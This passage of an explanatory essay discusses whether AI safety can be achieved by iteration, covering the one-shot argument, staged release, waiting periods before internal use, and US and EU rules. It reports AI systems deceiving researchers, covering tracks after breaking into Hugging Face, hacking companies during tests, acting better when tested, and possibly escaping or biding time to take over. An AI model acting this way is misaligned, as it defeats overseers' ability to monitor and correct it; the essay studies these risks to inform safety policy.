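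He returned to the argument in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), this time with examples from engineering. In November 1982 NASA sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Viking's engineers had sensibly given themselves a way to make repairs from Earth, but a mistake could destroy their ability to make those repairs.

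NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts of the probe on the ground but could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky's main point is that people can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, so any method for controlling stronger ones must work in conditions where no one has tested it. He compares testing weak AIs to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. They may repay the ten dollars because they hope to get the billion.

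John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) turns a similar idea into advice for researchers. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. Wentworth argues that if this process can make AI safe, people will probably survive anyway. He thinks AI kills everyone mostly in futures where the process fails, for instance because the problem is hidden, so he advises researchers to concentrate on those.

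This is a reason to study hidden faults, but it does not show that they are likely. Wentworth may also be too confident when he writes that, if people can see problems, "we can probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse". American submariners could see that their torpedoes were failing, but the Navy still took most of two years to find all the defects. People may fail to use a working method of correction, which would make research on visible faults more valuable than Wentworth's argument implies.

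In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Whether a try is critical in this sense depends on the AIs' position as well as their abilities, so a very capable AI with no access to anything important might not qualify. A critical try could also pass without anyone noticing, if the AIs were able to take over but had no wish to.

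### How much can earlier failures teach?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, replied to *AGI Ruin* that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything useful from experiments before it. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected to learn a lot from trial and error with earlier systems.

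In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that something can be learned from earlier systems but denies that it will be enough. As one commenter pointed out, the disagreement is therefore about how much of that learning will apply to later systems, which historical analogies cannot settle.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that if AI progress is continuous, as OpenAI maintains, the last harmless system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and people will have had practice on a long series of similar systems. Yudkowsky answers with the example of Germany's invasion of France in 1940, when German units crossed the border one after another but France could not rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

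Continuity is enough only if the feedback loop is also faster than the change it is meant to control. OpenAI repaired its safeguards for the long-running model within weeks. That would be fast enough if capabilities took years to become dangerous, but perhaps not if they took months, and probably not if AI systems were speeding up the research.

Early warning signs may help too. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, argued that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers "some chances to iterate". Events in 2026 partly support this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks, but OpenAI found out, and its tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra trying to deceive researchers.

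Such cases are encouraging, but they can only include attempts that somebody noticed. Developers may also remove a warning sign without fixing its cause, as Google did when it accidentally penalised written reasoning. Models can now often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example of people getting something complicated right the first time, by practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Apollo 10, for example, took a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the moon's surface two months before Apollo 11 landed. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that such practice may not be available. Unlike the moon, an AI that wanted power could behave differently during a rehearsal, because it would have a reason to wait until it could succeed.

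Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that each side in a war gets one try, and one side often succeeds. An AI attempting to take over might also have only one good chance. But this comparison may overstate people's odds, since they could defeat one attempt and still face another from a later system.

In the pilot example, suppose some harmful systems hide their faults completely and the pilot catches 90 per cent of the others. The plan is then worth more than never releasing the system only if fewer than about 38 per cent of harmful systems hide their faults this way. That share is roughly what the two sides would have to settle, and Christiano and Yudkowsky would presumably give very different figures for it. If the harm were as large as human extinction, the threshold would be far lower, so even someone who mostly agreed with Christiano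 might want better evidence before relying on a pilot.

### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, when physicists were planning the American atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone, so the physicists could not safely test for this danger with a trial explosion.

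An atomic explosion of any size might have ignited the atmosphere. Ordinary explosives could not get nearly hot enough to do this, so a trial with them would not have shown whether the danger was real. The physicists therefore had to work that out before the first atomic test, in July 1945.

Hans Bethe soon concluded from his calculations that ignition was extremely unlikely. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy nitrogen fusion could release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They did not know exactly how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed it fuses far more readily than seemed plausible.

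Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperatures they considered, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air that far, and another form of energy loss would have widened the margin. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The calculation was convincing because it only had to show that one quantity would stay below another under pessimistic assumptions, without predicting the explosion in detail. But physicists can still overlook something important. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.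 The scientists corrected their understanding afterwards, but a similar mistake in the work on the atmosphere might have left nobody alive to correct it.

Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligent AI, because researchers know of no quantity that would limit its behaviour as heat loss limits a fire. Yudkowsky does not expect mathematics to provide one and says that it cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. Anyone who accepts his argument is left with either not building such a system or, as Carlsmith prefers, keeping any single AI from reaching a position where its failure would be irreversible.

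## How can testing and gradual release be combined, and who should decide?

If people could survive a system's first failure, its developer can combine tests with small-scale use and widen access as the evidence improves. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Staff test the system for known faults and withhold it if the results are bad, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.
2. They write down which failures, and how many, would end the trial.
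3. A small group who know the risks use the system while staff monitor it.
4. If the failures reach the limit, staff withdraw the system, find the cause and repair it.
5. They test the repaired system, partly on failures that the repair team has not seen.
6. They give it to a larger group, with new limits, and keep monitoring.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a similar cycle for training. Staff who see signs of misalignment look for a rough cause, rewind the final stage of training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. They release the model, internally or externally, only once it appears well aligned.

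Staff can calculate the limit in the second step. Suppose a trial group will give an agent 30,000 tasks, and the company will accept one minor unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks, so it expects about three such actions. If it sets the limit at eight, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of stopping an agent that meets the standard, and about a 98 per cent chance of stopping one that is five times worse. If staff don't fix the number beforehand, they can explain away each failure, as the Bureau of Ordnance did with its torpedoes. If a failure could do irreversible harm, the limit should be one, and near misses should count towards it.

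OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits of this kind for whole companies. Each company would stop at common limits on its models' capabilities until its ability to understand and monitor them reached a set milestone. One possible measure of capability is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a model could stay within the limit while becoming much better at hacking.

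### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic followed part of this procedure with its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws. In June it limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners and released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public.

The partners were good first users because they could repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool, and because Anthropic knew who they were. But they were using Mythos, so they could not test Fable 5's additional safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got past within days. Where possible, a trial group should use the same version that the next group will get.

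Most Anthropic employees also had Mythos more than a month before the partners did, and more than three months before the public had Fable 5. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* discusses a chart that dates an early version of Mythos Preview to late February, when most employees could first use it.

AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public unless the company also delays development and its own use of the model. Otherwise, the company can keep building on a model that few outsiders can examine. This is a good objection to treating a restricted release as a pause, but it does not show that Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone.

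### Should staff have to wait?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before public release can come too late. It points out that staff could misuse a model before then, that the model could misbehave while they use it, and that someone could steal its weights even if nobody is using it.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warned that companies often run models internally without important safeguards (Gioino, *We can't trust them completely*, October 2026). OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Chan also suspected that companies' published evaluations do not represent how they actually use the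 models.

Testers sometimes have a good reason to remove a safeguard. For example, they cannot measure a model's hacking ability if a classifier blocks every attempt. But removing a safeguard makes isolation and monitoring more important.

In November 2026 two writers proposed quite different rules for internal use. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) calls for a legislature to set a minimum wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the wait ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could keep training it.

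The rule would apply when a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a particular version early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage. Wang expects the wait to grow because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents take longer to find.

Ten days would probably be enough to expose behaviour like that of OpenAI's long-running model. But testers would have to set the model up the way staff would use it, or they would repeat the mistake Chan describes. The wait also ends on a set date whether or not the model has passed any tests, so it would work better with a stopping condition.

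Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Outsiders could then examine the models used to help build the next generation. Between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models scored an average of about five points higher than its public ones on a capability index. The rule would close that gap for research, and millions of users might find faults that a few testers had missed.

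However, Brinton's rule would also give a company that wanted to use its best model a strong reason to release it too early. Under that rule, OpenAI's researchers could not have used GPT-6.1 Astra after the company withheld it from the public, whereas Wang's rule would have let them use it once the waiting period ended. Brinton's rule also has a loophole if releasing Fable 5 counts as releasing Mythos 5, since staff could then work with a version the public had never seen. Wang's rule seems safer for models with dangerous abilities, while Brinton's would do more for transparency.

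Companies would lose something under either rule. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, called the first Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying the model let his team bring some plans forward by six months.

The effect on progress as a whole may be smaller. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to an existing model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers could keep using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on that model of progress, but they suggest that waiting periods could allow time for tests without much delay, and that they would not give society an extra year or two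 to prepare.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving later models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary wait almost worthless, calculating in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that it would add 84 days over six generations of models. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down whatever its rivals do.

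Amodei has shown some willingness to delay alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that had to wait 90 days while the others did not could lose most of its lead. This is a good reason to require the wait by law, but a weaker reason for a company to do nothing until such a law exists.

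Somebody would also have to check that staff were waiting, because a hash can prove which version a company registered but not that nobody used it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log the work done on all their chips, including who ran it and which model they used. They admit that the basic scheme would be too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. A company with 100,000 identical chips could still misreport what about 6,000 of them were doing.

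### Amodei's case for outside testing

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that companies should no longer have the final say over release. He had previously supported laws that required only openness, partly because of the Collingridge dilemma, but he thought that reason no longer held because Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure.

Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval. He would require developers above a threshold of computing power to let a qualified third party test their models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

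Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The concern is reasonable because large companies can more easily afford tests and lawyers. A computing threshold would reduce it by exempting most small developers, but would still cover a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

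The state of testing is a more serious difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a similar plan from OpenAI and found that it specified measurement methods, risk thresholds and testing organisations in much less detail than its override of state laws. Most of what the system needed did not yet exist. AI is also harder to test than aircraft because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

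Weak tests can justify blocking a model that fails them, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is safe. Amodei's position on lawsuits is therefore important. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care.

Government officials may not be ready to run such a system either. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that the Trump administration hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to lead its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and fired him within days. The article expresses doubt that the administration can soon write a good safety standard, while acknowledging that the dangers are serious.

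Officials are already blocking models. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) said the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". This gives the government a veto without the published stopping conditions that would make its decisions predictable. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

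### What the laws require

The American state laws concentrate on disclosure, while the EU's AI Act also requires testing:

| Law | Main duties before release | Main duties after release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
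| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay | These duties have applied since August 2025 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York and California deadlines and puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that has to publish a framework. The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

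Neither the three state laws nor the EU's Act makes a company wait for approval to release these models, though the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Act mostly covers models on the European market, so it largely doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. California goes a little further, requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

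The US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation on releases, but in practice the government has had more power than that and used export controls to force the suspension of Fable 5. The White House's SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three broader systems, none of which was law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

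Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, announced an outline on 19 November in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow. It could require human oversight of AI research, and so prohibit fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against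 other people.

This is the only one of the three that clearly puts testing before a company's own use of a model. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, or in about July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, which would help with a known danger.

### Which parts of the feedback loop the rules cover

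Testing before deployment can prevent some failures, and reporting rules help outsiders notice the rest. How much these rules help depends on what counts as an incident. A commentary from the Canary Institute, *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), examines the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, before Trahan revised it. That version would have required developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This would include every escape from a test environment, in the commentary's interpretation.

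Under that reading, OpenAI might have had to report its first warning signs more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The commentary also warns that such a rule could be dangerous, because developers trying to reduce their reports could accidentally teach models to escape only when nobody is watching, instead of teaching them not to escape at all.

The rules do less to help investigators find out why incidents happen. Until officials wrote further requirements, a report under the July bill needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. Officials could not demand documents or compel testimony. The commentary contrasts this with aviation, in which one body collects confidential reports and another, with legal powers, investigates crashes. Auditors and embedded evaluators could partly fill the gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,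 Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. But people who work inside one company may not see that a rival has had the same failure.

Several proposals would make it easier to stop a faulty system. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary suspend even internal use for 45 days, or 90 under a final order, in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

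Repair gets the least attention. Regulators can demand a report, stop a model and in some cases refuse to let it return. But none of the four laws specifically requires a developer to show that a repair removed the cause of a failure, and neither do the three main bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them. A regulator could add this requirement by making the developer retest the system on failures that the repair team had never seen. Even then, if a model's weights had been published, no regulator could guarantee that the repair reached every copy.
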